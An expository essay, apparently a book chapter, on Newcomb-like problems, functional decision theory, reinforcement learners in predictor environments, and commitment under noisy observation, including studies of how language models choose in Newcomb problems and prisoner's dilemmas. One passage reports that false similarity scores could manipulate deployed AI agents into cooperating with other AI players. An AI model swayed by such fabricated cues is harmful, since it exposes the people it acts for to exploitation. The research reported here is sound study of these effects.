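The causal theory that does well in Weatherson's game is Dmitri Gallow's. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, develops the idea behind it as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe doesn't want to say that choosing well has nothing to do with getting rich. She ends up proposing that it shows in the wealth a person *creates*, and not in the wealth she has. To find out what a choice earned, we compare it with the alternative in each state of the world that the agent can't affect, and average the differences:

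earnings of A = the sum, over the states K, of Pr(K | A) × [V(A, K) − V(B, K)]

Here B is the alternative to A, V is the payoff, and Pr(K | A) is the probability of the state given that the agent chooses A. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores $1,000 and one-boxing scores −$1,000, because the $1,000 was available whatever the opaque box held. Chloe regards the million as an inheritance, and inheriting a fortune doesn't show that someone invests wisely.

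Erica illustrates a drawback of this with a game involving two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time. People who take X get $10 on average, which is $10 less than Y would have given them. People who take Y get $20, which is $70 less than X would have given them on average. Chloe takes X because the shortfall is smaller, and on average makes half as much as Erica, who takes Y. Erica thinks this is silly. Chloe replies that people can end up poorer because they are rational.

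Gallow shows that a two-boxer can consistently connect rationality with riches, but Chloe's definition of earning won't persuade a one-boxer. The definition is based on the assumption that what matters is how much the other choice would have brought with the contents of the box held fixed, and Erica denies this.

Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this problem is general. Comparing two people's winnings tells us who chose better only if they faced the same choice, and *Why ain'cha rich?* explains that the two sides disagree about what counts as the same choice. Schwarz holds fixed everything outside the agent's control, including the contents of the opaque box, and by that standard two-boxers always do better by $1,000. Ahmed holds fixed what the agent knows, and by that standard one-boxers do better. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his standard without begging the question, and says that nobody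 else can justify theirs without doing so either.

### Functional decision theory and "fair" problems

Some people take the taunt as a reason to reject both theories. One alternative is functional decision theory, which says you should choose as if fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever it is run or modelled. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain it with calculators in *Functional Decision Theory*. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336, though neither affects the other. Similarly, if a predictor has an accurate model of you, your decision and the model's output will match. So you should choose the output that is best given that it will come up in both places, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box.

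The theory differs from evidential decision theory when a correlation doesn't come from a model of the agent. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. On the usual account, an evidential decision theorist who would enjoy smoking refrains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion isn't working out what she will decide. She is an abstainer in Newcomb's problem, but doesn't abstain from everything that correlates with bad outcomes. (Schwarz finds it convincing that such lesion cases would have to be highly unusual, so they may not count for much against evidential decision theory.)

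Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win everywhere. A predictor could reward people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to choose. They claim that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, regardless of how or why they do so.

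We can test this notion on two other predictors. The first scans people's brains and fills the opaque box only for those who follow evidential decision theory. A functional decision theorist could leave the thousand behind every time and still find the box empty, so this problem is unfair, and the winners' riches are no evidence of how well they chose.

The second predictor checks only whether the option exists, so it fills the opaque box if and only if someone has bolted the transparent box to the floor. The bolted agent and the binder each get a million. The abstainer finds an empty box, even though it would have left the thousand alone too. This problem is also unfair, because agents who would behave identically get different payoffs. A functional decision theorist who arrives to find no bolt can't affect the contents through any decision she makes there, so she doesn't choose badly when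 she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

But suppose she knew about this rule the day before, had a chance to bolt the box down, and declined. The problem that begins the day before is fair, because her payoff depends on whether she uses the bolt. Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists would all have used it, and declining was a $999,000 mistake. So whether a problem is fair depends on when we take it to begin. The night cashier may be in a similar position. If robbers go only by a sign saying that staff can't open the safe, a cashier who knows the combination but would never open the safe is no safer than one who would open it at once. Putting up the sign and making it true would help either of them.

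Yudkowsky and Soares mention a harder case for their definition of fairness. Someone has a copy of a functional decision theorist and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The payoffs depend only on actions, but the functional decision theorist is bound to lose and others may not. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is intuitively unfair to her, and they don't have a general way of correcting for it. Schwarz makes the more basic objection that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem *itself* unfair, since the outcome depends partly on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. He thinks functional decision theorists may come out ahead in many fair problems on some reading of "fair", but that such a reading would be tailored to their theory.

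### Blackmail and the bomb

Blackmail is one of the more attractive applications of functional decision theory. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, it stops only if the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Causal and evidential decision theorists would pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, so they get blackmailed. They would buy a device that made payment impossible. A functional decision theorist would refuse to pay even without the device, so the blackmailer leaves her alone.

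If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, a refuser will occasionally face the running program. Refusing still costs less on average if this happens less than once in a thousand times, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1,000,000 has the same average cost as a certain loss of $1,000.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers an agent who is disposed to refuse blackmail but is blackmailed anyway. She could escape ruin by paying a single dollar, and nothing like this will ever happen to her again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay, because it is too late for her to avoid being blackmailed. He grants that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent should take into account the blackmail the agent avoids. But the engineer could also build a causal decision theorist with a strong sense of pride, who would rather be ruined than give in. This agent would refuse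 because of what it wants, so it would not need a new theory of choice.

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a more extreme example, Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. She left a note saying she predicted you would take Right, so the bomb is in Left. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

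Causal and evidential decision theorists pay the $100, but according to MacAskill, a functional decision theorist takes Left. If her decision procedure's output were "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. But she can see the bomb, and MacAskill argues that any plausible theory must imply that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the better one.

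Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, defends the choice of Left by asking how each policy does on average before the agent sees anything. People who always take Right lose $100 every time, while those who always take Left lose nothing, except for the one in a trillion trillion who burns. By this standard, Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. A reply beneath the critique adds that we should specify how people come to face a decision problem and judge agents by how they deal with that whole process.

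Another reply is that the story leaves open what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. In that case, anyone who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made her one mistake, and can take Right without changing what the simulation did. The policy argument for burning works only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

Demski's calculation is correct, but MacAskill can accept it. He judges dispositions and acts separately, much as Parfit did against Gauthier. On his view, it may be best to be the kind of person who refuses to pay blackmailers, even though paying is right once the letter arrives. They still disagree about whether someone looking at a bomb should care about the average over situations she knows she isn't in. It is hard to believe that she should. Someone who agrees with MacAskill here can still think it would have been wise for her to make herself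 unable to take Right before the prediction.

### How does the predictor know?

MacAskill also points out that a predictor doesn't need a model of you. Scots might tend to take one box and English people both, and the predictor might base its prediction on nationality alone. Functional decision theory would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, because nothing is running or modelling your decision procedure. He thinks this undermines the theory, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

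The statistician Radford Neal thinks that the right choice in Newcomb's problem should depend on how the predictor works. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that people could build a real Newcomb problem today, because a predictor using ordinary statistical patterns could be accurate enough for evidential decision theorists to take one box. He thinks it is clear that we should take both boxes once we spell out how such a predictor works.

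But Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. If any system that runs the right processes has a mind, the simulation would be conscious, and you couldn't tell whether you were the participant or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice *causes* the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If you think there is an even chance of this and you care about what the real participant gets, taking one box has an even chance of producing a million dollars and costs at most a thousand. So a causal decision theorist takes one box. Neal adds that if the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, it may be best to choose at random.

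On MacAskill's reading, functional decision theorists would also take both boxes against a predictor that relies on statistical patterns and one box against a simulator. Functional and evidential decision theory therefore agree here, but for different reasons. An evidential decision theorist considers how accurate the predictor is and what she already knows about the basis for the forecast. If she knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor looked at nothing else, her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so she should take the thousand, as Blue should have done.

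## Do learning systems discover that an option is costing them?

Every agent discussed so far has known that it faced a predictor and roughly how the predictor behaved. Many AI systems instead have to learn from experience which actions earn reward, without being told that their environment responds to what they *would* do. Such a system might keep using an option that loses it far more reward than the option brings in.

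In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. To collect more reward, it adjusts its policy, the rule that determines what it does in every situation. Designers usually assume that the environment responds only to the actions the agent actually takes.

### The Tempting Button

In an ordinary environment, the next reward depends on what has happened so far. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes extended environments, where the reward can also depend on the agent itself. The environment can simulate the agent to find out what it would do in a situation that hasn't arisen, and set the reward accordingly. An ordinary learning agent can run in such an environment without any changes.

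One example is the Tempting Button. On a random quarter of turns, the agent is in a room with a button and gets +1 for pushing it or −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns there is no button, and the agent's actions don't affect its reward. Instead, the environment simulates the agent in the same room with a button added. If the simulated agent pushes the button, the real agent gets −1. Otherwise, the real agent gets +1.

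An agent that pushes every button averages 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5 per turn, while one that never pushes averages 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = +0.5. An inflexible agent with no push action would therefore do much better than a flexible one that takes every free reward. An agent that pushes with probability *q* averages 0.5 − *q*.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 turns with each of five random seeds. Q-learning and DQN estimate how much reward each action leads to and favour the action with the highest estimate. A2C and PPO adjust the agent's policy directly.

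| Agent | Average reward per turn | Push rate that would give this average |
|---|---|---|
| Never pushes | +0.50 | 0% |
| PPO | −0.24 | 74% |
| Q-learning | −0.45 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.47 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.50 | nearly 100% |
| Always pushes | −0.50 | 100% |

The last column comes from the formula 0.5 − *q*. It is only a rough guide, since the learners changed their behaviour as they trained. But all four did worse than an agent that tossed a coin at each button, which would average zero.

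Every comparison between actions favours pushing the button. Whenever there is a button, pushing it earns two points more than not pushing and has no effect on which room comes next. In a room without a button, the learner gets the same reward whatever it does, so the punishments appear unrelated to its actions. A2C and PPO adjust their policies directly, but they have the same problem because they still credit each action with the reward that followed it.

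Alexander and colleagues think an agent could realise what was happening only by asking itself what it would do if there were a button. That seems too strong, because an agent could also never push the button for a thousand turns, always push it for the next thousand, and compare its total rewards. But this requires comparing policies, and these learners compare actions.

### An agent that freezes in situations it would never reach

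An extended environment can also respond to what an agent would do after an action it would never take. For example, an environment could give one point at the start if the agent would do *a* after doing *b*. Two agents that always do *a* in practice will never be in that situation. If one would do *a* there and the other would do *b*, they get different rewards even though they always take the same actions.

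Alexander and colleagues use this fact to improve some learners. Their modification, the "reality check", makes an agent test whether it would have taken the actions recorded in its history. If it would have, it acts as normal; otherwise, it treats the situation as unreal and repeats its first action forever.

The test used an environment that rewards agents for ignoring rewards. At each step, the environment computes what the agent would have done if every past reward had been zero, and gives a reward of +1 if the agent's real action matches and −1 if it doesn't. An ordinary learner finds this hard to predict, because the simulated copy keeps behaving differently. A learner with the reality check soon finds it easy. With the rewards erased, the history contains actions that the simulated copy wouldn't have taken, so the copy freezes on one action. From then on the environment rewards that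 action, which any competent learner can discover.

The experiment combined this environment with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A second experiment rewarded the agent for acting as if it learned at half its speed. Each experiment ran for 10,000 episodes and was repeated ten times. The modification significantly improved both DQN and PPO. The modified agents gained from being inflexible in situations that never come up, without doing worse in the situations they faced.

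The reality check can't help with the Tempting Button. That environment changes only the latest observation, by adding a button, so the agent's past actions are still ones it would have taken. The simulated agent therefore passes the check and pushes the button.

### Why learners settle on taking both boxes

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its action. They proved that learners which estimate the value of each action can settle only on *ratifiable* policies in these environments.

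A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes is at least as good as any alternative when the environment's response to that policy stays fixed.

The theorem requires that, in the long run, the learner almost always takes the action it estimates to be best. It also requires that, if the learner's policy settles, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Common algorithms meet this second condition if they never stop exploring, learn at suitable rates, and face an environment that doesn't respond abruptly to small changes in the policy. The theorem holds because a learner that settled on a policy while another action was better would keep trying that action occasionally, notice that it was better, and switch, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

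In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's probability of taking only the opaque box, and fills that box with the same probability. An agent that always takes only the opaque box gets 10 per round, and one that always takes both gets 5.

Suppose a learner starts out taking only the opaque box nearly every time. The box is nearly always full, so the learner usually gets 10. Occasionally it experiments by taking both boxes and gets 15, so its estimate for taking both rises above its estimate for taking one, and it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often. Eventually the learner takes both boxes nearly every time and gets 5. When it experiments with taking one box, it gets nothing, which seems to confirm that taking both is better. Taking both boxes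 is the only ratifiable policy here, but it gets half as much as the best policy.

A learner that couldn't take the transparent box would have got 10 every round. So would one that started out taking one box, as long as it stopped experimenting before it discovered the 15. Bell and colleagues prove that learners who don't explore forever must meet only a weaker condition, which any policy that always does the same thing satisfies.

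A learner does much better if the predictor forecasts each individual action, including experiments. When the learner occasionally tries taking both boxes, it usually finds the opaque box empty. If the predictor is accurate enough, taking one box pays more on average, so the learner comes to do that. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They think the version in which the predictor forecasts the learner's policy is more realistic for AI, because someone who knows a program's source code may know how likely the program is to take an action without knowing how its random numbers will come out.

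Ratifiable policies aren't always bad. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted which of two cities you will be in and is waiting there. Your best policy is to choose between the cities at random with equal probability, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. Some learners still can't settle on it. A learner that almost always takes the action it rates highest never mixes evenly, so its preferred city keeps changing. Learners that choose more randomly at first and gradually become less random did settle on the best mixture in a variant of this problem, as long as the randomness decreased slowly enough.

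Bell and colleagues also note that when an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when the two form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy. A learner of this kind can therefore settle only on betrayal in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself.

### Learners that score whole policies

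A learner can avoid this trap by assigning values to policies instead of actions. It might take one box for a hundred rounds, then both boxes for a hundred rounds, and keep whichever policy earned more. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box would earn an average of 10 per round and taking both would earn 5. With the Tempting Button, the better policy would average +0.5 and the other −0.5. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite shows that such learners generally end up with the policy that evidential decision theory would pick from those the learners considered.

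But the better policy has to be among those considered, and the number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of situations. With two actions and ten situations, there are already 1,024 policies that always take the same action in the same situation. Researchers have tried training a system to predict how well a policy will do from a description of it, so that the agent needn't try every policy. Bell and colleagues think this could avoid the problem in principle, but say it isn't yet clear how practical it is.

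To discover that having an option is a disadvantage, a learning system also needs an environment that responds to the policy being tried. A self-driving car might choose each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. If other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving will probably look better because it causes fewer accidents. But once many careful self-driving cars are on the road, people learn that they rarely take risks, and may cut them off or refuse to give way. Bell and colleagues report that drivers have done this to real self-driving cars. Even a trial that scored entire days of driving would miss this problem, because other drivers would not yet have learned what to expect.

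*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice between policies separately from the learning. Its agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, an approach to uncertainty in which an agent may consider several hypotheses possible without assigning them probabilities. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. By Lewis's formula, taking one box is better with these prizes when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

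This confirms that scoring policies gives the right answer, but the agent had nothing to discover because Aryal and colleagues gave it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The worst-case reasoning also seems to have made no difference, since the agent had only one hypothesis to consider. In another of their experiments, the agent does learn, but the environment does not respond to its policy.

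### When someone else hands out the reward

So far the reward has been the payoff itself, but often a person or another program decides how much reward an agent deserves. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which decision theory an agent will appear to follow when it tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it. He assumes the agent already understands its situation and leaves the learning process aside.

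If the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made, she can base the score on that. The agent's own decision theory then determines what it does, so an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both.

But suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took and has to estimate how much money there was. If the predictor is reliable, an overseer who uses evidential decision theory scores taking one box much higher, while one who uses causal decision theory always scores taking both boxes $1,000 higher. The agent is only trying to get a high score, so it does what the overseer's theory recommends, whatever its own theory is.

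This matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers train them partly on ratings of their answers. Someone who rates an answer about Newcomb's problem never sees any boxes or money. If the rater thinks taking both boxes is rational, the model will learn to give that answer, and no amount of such training would teach the model that taking both boxes earns less money.

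Training models against copies of themselves could have a similar effect. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player may take $1,000, and gets $1,000,000 if the other player doesn't take theirs. Suppose developers sample many answers from a model, pair them at random, and reinforce the ones that earn more than average. If a fraction *c* of the answers decline the $1,000, those answers earn *c* × $1,000,000 on average, and the answers that take it earn $1,000 more. Training therefore favours taking the $1,000, whatever *c* is, until every answer takes it. A model that used to earn $1,000,000 per game then earns $1,000.

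### What language models say they would do

Much of the evidence on language models comes from a set of multiple-choice questions that Oesterheld and his co-authors published in 2024, now known as DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 537 questions about Newcomb-like problems. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as what a given decision theory recommends, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, for example on whether to take one box.

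Oesterheld and his co-authors found that more capable models tended to hold views closer to evidential decision theory. Anthropic found the same pattern in 2026 when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7. A Latvian university thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, asked 15 models about 64 problems and collected 5,760 responses, of which an average of 84% favoured the evidential answer. The models answered 94% of questions about evidential decision theory correctly, but only 49% of those about causal decision theory, so some of their apparent preference may reflect a poor grasp of causal decision theory.

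These models may well have learned their views from the large amount of writing about Newcomb's problem online. Recommending one box in a familiar puzzle is very different from noticing, in an unfamiliar setting, that having an option makes you worse off.

### Do models cooperate with agents like themselves?

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten decisions from each model at each level.

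When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed the other player essentially every time. Similarity changed this for most of them:

| Models | Behaviour as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always betray at 0%, and always cooperate from somewhere between 60% and 80% upwards |
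| GPT 5.4 mini | Always betrays |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but falls back to 0% above that |
| GPT-4o | Chooses fairly randomly throughout, and cooperates slightly more as the score rises |

The details of these curves are uncertain because each point reflects only ten decisions. Claude's fall at high scores also disappeared when the instructions named a test on which the score was supposedly based.

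Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the models' reasons. The models nearly always tried to get the best result for themselves and hardly ever mentioned the total benefit to both players. As the score rose, they argued more often that the other player would probably reason as they did, so if they cooperated, both would. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't affect, and betrayed that player even at 100%.

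Kundu and colleagues model the first kind of reasoning by treating the score as the probability that the other player will make the same change of strategy as you. With their payoffs, mutual cooperation is then stable for any probability above a half. Most of the models needed somewhat more similarity than that before they cooperated every time. They cooperated less in a game with several other players, and some also cooperated less when the instructions presented the same information as a measure of *difference*.

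The models had to work out what followed from the payoffs and similarity score in their instructions, rather than learn it by losing. Six of the nine reached conclusions that would serve them well against a player who really did think as they did. The learners did less well with the Tempting Button.

But the models were poor at judging whether the score was informative. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In a follow-up, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how another player will act. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised it as noise, but when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

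Kundu and colleagues also measured the models' actual similarity by comparing their answers to existing tests. On personality and moral questions the scores were high, and the models then mostly cooperated, reaching about 72% of the best joint result. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, their answers often differed, and they betrayed each other almost every time. When a model instead rated its own similarity to another after reading the other's answers and reasoning, it usually gave a high score, even on Humanity's Last Exam.

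Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use false similarity scores to manipulate deployed AI agents. A model that cooperates because of a false score gets the worst payoff in the game if the other player defects, and it would have done better without the option to cooperate.

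## How clearly must others see that an option is missing?

If robbers don't know that the night cashier can't open the safe, they come anyway, and he can't give them what they want. He is then worse off than a cashier who can open it. An agent that lacks an option without others knowing has the disadvantages of lacking it but gets no reward.

Most real observers can tell only imperfectly whether an agent lacks an option. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor barely better than a coin toss is accurate enough for an agent that can't take both boxes to do better on average, but only because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. When people make agreements, the prizes are usually closer in size, so observers need to be more accurate. A trustworthy person can also misjudge the people she deals with.

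### How well must cooperators recognise each other?

Gauthier's case for keeping agreements assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guessing, but not infallibly.

Suppose that two people meet and each can cooperate or not. Someone who exploits a cooperating partner gets 1, and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets u″, and if neither does, each gets u′, where u″ is larger than u′ and both lie between 0 and 1. *Cooperators* cooperate only with people they take to be cooperators. *Opportunists* never cooperate, but gladly exploit anyone who does. Three probabilities then matter:

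- *p* is the chance that two cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that an opportunist who meets a cooperator manages to exploit her.
- *r* is the share of cooperators in the population, and so the chance of meeting one.

In every other case nobody cooperates, and both people get u′. Compared with that baseline, a cooperator gains u″ − u′ when she meets and recognises another cooperator, and loses u′ when an opportunist exploits her. An opportunist gains 1 − u′ when he exploits a cooperator. Their average payoffs are therefore:

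cooperator: u′ + r × p × (u″ − u′) − (1 − r) × q × u′

opportunist: u′ + r × q × (1 − u′)

The cooperator does better when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + [(1 − r) × u′] / [r × (u″ − u′)]

The first fraction on the right compares an opportunist's gain from exploiting someone with the gain to each of two cooperators from working together. The other fraction reflects the cooperator's losses to opportunists and shrinks as cooperators become more common.

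If u″ = 2/3, u′ = 1/3 and r = 1/2, the fractions are 2 and 1, so the cooperative disposition does better only if *p* is more than three times *q*. If cooperators recognise each other 60% of the time and opportunists exploit them 15% of the time, cooperators average 0.41 and opportunists 0.38. If opportunists instead exploit them 25% of the time, cooperators average 0.39 and opportunists 0.42.

With these payoffs, the condition simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of people who are cooperators. *p* must be more than about 2.1 times *q* when 90% are cooperators, and more than 11 times *q* when only 10% are.

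The threshold restricts only the ratio of *p* to *q*. In the half-and-half population, cooperators who recognise each other 10% of the time still come out ahead if opportunists exploit them 3% of the time, while cooperators who recognise each other 90% of the time fall behind if opportunists exploit them 35% of the time. Cooperators therefore benefit from suspicion as long as it lowers *q* by a larger proportion than *p*.

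Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, as when a cooperator mistakes another cooperator for an opportunist and takes advantage of her. We can include this by assuming that cooperators judge everyone they meet correctly with the same probability, *a*. With the payoffs above, cooperating lowers your payoff by 1/3 and raises the other person's by 2/3, whatever they do. In the half-and-half population, cooperators do better than opportunists if *a* is above 75%. If only one person in ten is a cooperator, *a* must be above about 92%.

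Franssen still thinks that Gauthier's argument fails as an account of strategic choice. He says it may apply only to a single person entering a population that follows rules rather than choosing rationally. The derivation does treat *r* as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, *r* depends on what they choose. If *p* is four times *q*, for example, cooperators do better only if they make up more than a third of the population. If people copy whoever is doing better, a population that starts with fewer cooperators will end up with none, although everyone would be better off if all were cooperators.

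### One per cent of noise

Unlike Gauthier's cooperators, who have a settled disposition, a binder acts to remove an option, and others have to find out that it did. Even a tiny chance of error seems to matter a great deal here, since Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that an agent loses the advantage of committing first if others observe its choice with even slight noise.

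Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example. A leader and a follower each choose S or C, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader chooses C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If they choose at the same time, the leader gets one more point from C whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and also chooses C, so each gets 4.

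Now suppose the leader chooses first, in full view of the follower, and cannot change its choice. If it chooses S, the follower does better by also choosing S, and the leader gets 5. If it chooses C, the follower answers with C, and the leader gets 4. So the leader chooses S, and gains one point from visibly being unable to switch back to C.

Next, suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice, and the report is wrong 1% of the time. A strategy is *pure* if it always does the same thing in the same situation, and *mixed* if it sometimes randomises. There is no equilibrium in pure strategies where the leader chooses S. In such an equilibrium, the follower would be responding optimally to a leader who always chooses S, and so would treat any report of C as an error. The follower would therefore choose S whatever the report, and the leader could get 6 instead of 5 by switching to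 C.

In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, both choose C and the follower ignores the report. This holds for any chance of error above zero, however small.

The follower ignores a report that is 99% reliable only because it is already certain what the leader will choose, and no evidence can change a belief held with certainty. A little doubt can make the follower use the report. Suppose that 2% of leaders are unable to choose C and that the follower expects all the others to choose it. A report of S is then about twice as likely to be true as false, so the follower should believe it and choose S. A leader who can choose either option will now average 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so it does better to commit to S. In this example, the follower should believe a report of S if the share of leaders who cannot choose C is larger than the chance of a false report.

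Mistakes by the leaders could create the same doubt. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) credits Birgitte Adolph with showing that commitment regains its value if players also make mistakes in carrying out their strategies.

### The reply from mixed strategies

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's claim depends crucially on considering only pure strategies. If players may randomise, there is also an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation.

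With 1% noise, the leader in this equilibrium chooses S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. A report of S is almost certainly true, so the follower answers with S. A report of C is equally likely to come from a leader who chose C and from an error, so the follower does equally well with either answer. It chooses S 49% of the time, which gives the leader an average of 4.99 from either choice. The report stays informative because the leader sometimes chooses C. The risk that the follower will answer a report of C with C keeps the leader from choosing C more often.

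Turocy calculated every equilibrium of the game with 1% noise and found three. The leader always chooses C in the first, chooses S 1% of the time in the second, and chooses S 99% of the time in the third. Its average payoffs are 4, 4.01 and 4.99 respectively. The third equilibrium, in which the leader usually commits itself, exists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, the leader averages 4.5, so it keeps half the advantage it would have with perfect observation.

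Van Damme and Hurkens's point extends to games with more players. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, barring special coincidences in the payoffs, there is always at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation that still approximately holds when observation is slightly noisy. But *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* finds that this result fails in a class of games where the value of a commitment depends on prices that other agents set.

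Noise therefore doesn't have to destroy the value of commitment, but it adds an equilibrium in which commitment is worth nothing. Which equilibrium we should expect depends on how the players arrive at their strategies.

### Which equilibrium do players reach?

Oechssler and Schlag studied populations in which more successful strategies spread. With noise, almost every process they analysed could lead to an outcome where nobody commits. In finite populations whose members occasionally switch strategy at random, this was the only long-run outcome once the population was large enough (more than 100 in each role with 1% noise). Anyone who abandons the no-commitment equilibrium earns slightly less, so the population tends to return to it. At the mixed equilibrium, all the strategies in use earn the same, and in one standard process the population circles around it without settling.

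Only one process always led to commitment, the one in which players continually switch to the best response to the whole population's current behavior. Oechssler and Schlag think this requires somewhat unrealistic amounts of information.

People in a laboratory did much better than this suggests. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students play a similar game for up to 6.40 German marks a round. Each leader put a note of its decision in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or a false report on the outside. The follower read the report, made a choice, and only then opened the envelope. Players kept the same role but had a new partner every round.

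| Chance of a false report | Rounds | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

At first, 10% noise discouraged leaders from committing, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but with experience most of them committed anyway. Leaders in the group with no noise didn't improve. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, since the game was so simple that some players seemed to try C just for a change.

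Followers mostly believed the reports. They chose C 7.5% of the time after a report of S, and 10.4% of the time when they saw that the leader had actually chosen S. Leaders learned that followers would believe them and committed themselves more often.

Huck and Müller think experienced players may have reached the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour. The leaders' behaviour in the final rounds is consistent with this, but the followers' fits less well. In that equilibrium, a follower who receives a report of C should choose S 49% of the time with 1% noise and 38% of the time with 10% noise. Over all the rounds with noise, followers did so only about one time in seven. The final rounds produced too few reports of C to be sure, but most of what the followers did can be explained by their simply trusting the reports. When 10% of reports are false, a leader facing a trusting follower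 averages 4.48 marks from S and 3.52 from C, so commitment is still worthwhile.

This trust was reasonable because leaders could influence the reports only through their choices. They drew the chips themselves but couldn't pick the number. If a leader could have paid to have "S" written on the envelope whatever was inside, followers would soon have had good reason to stop believing it.

### Errors the agent can cause

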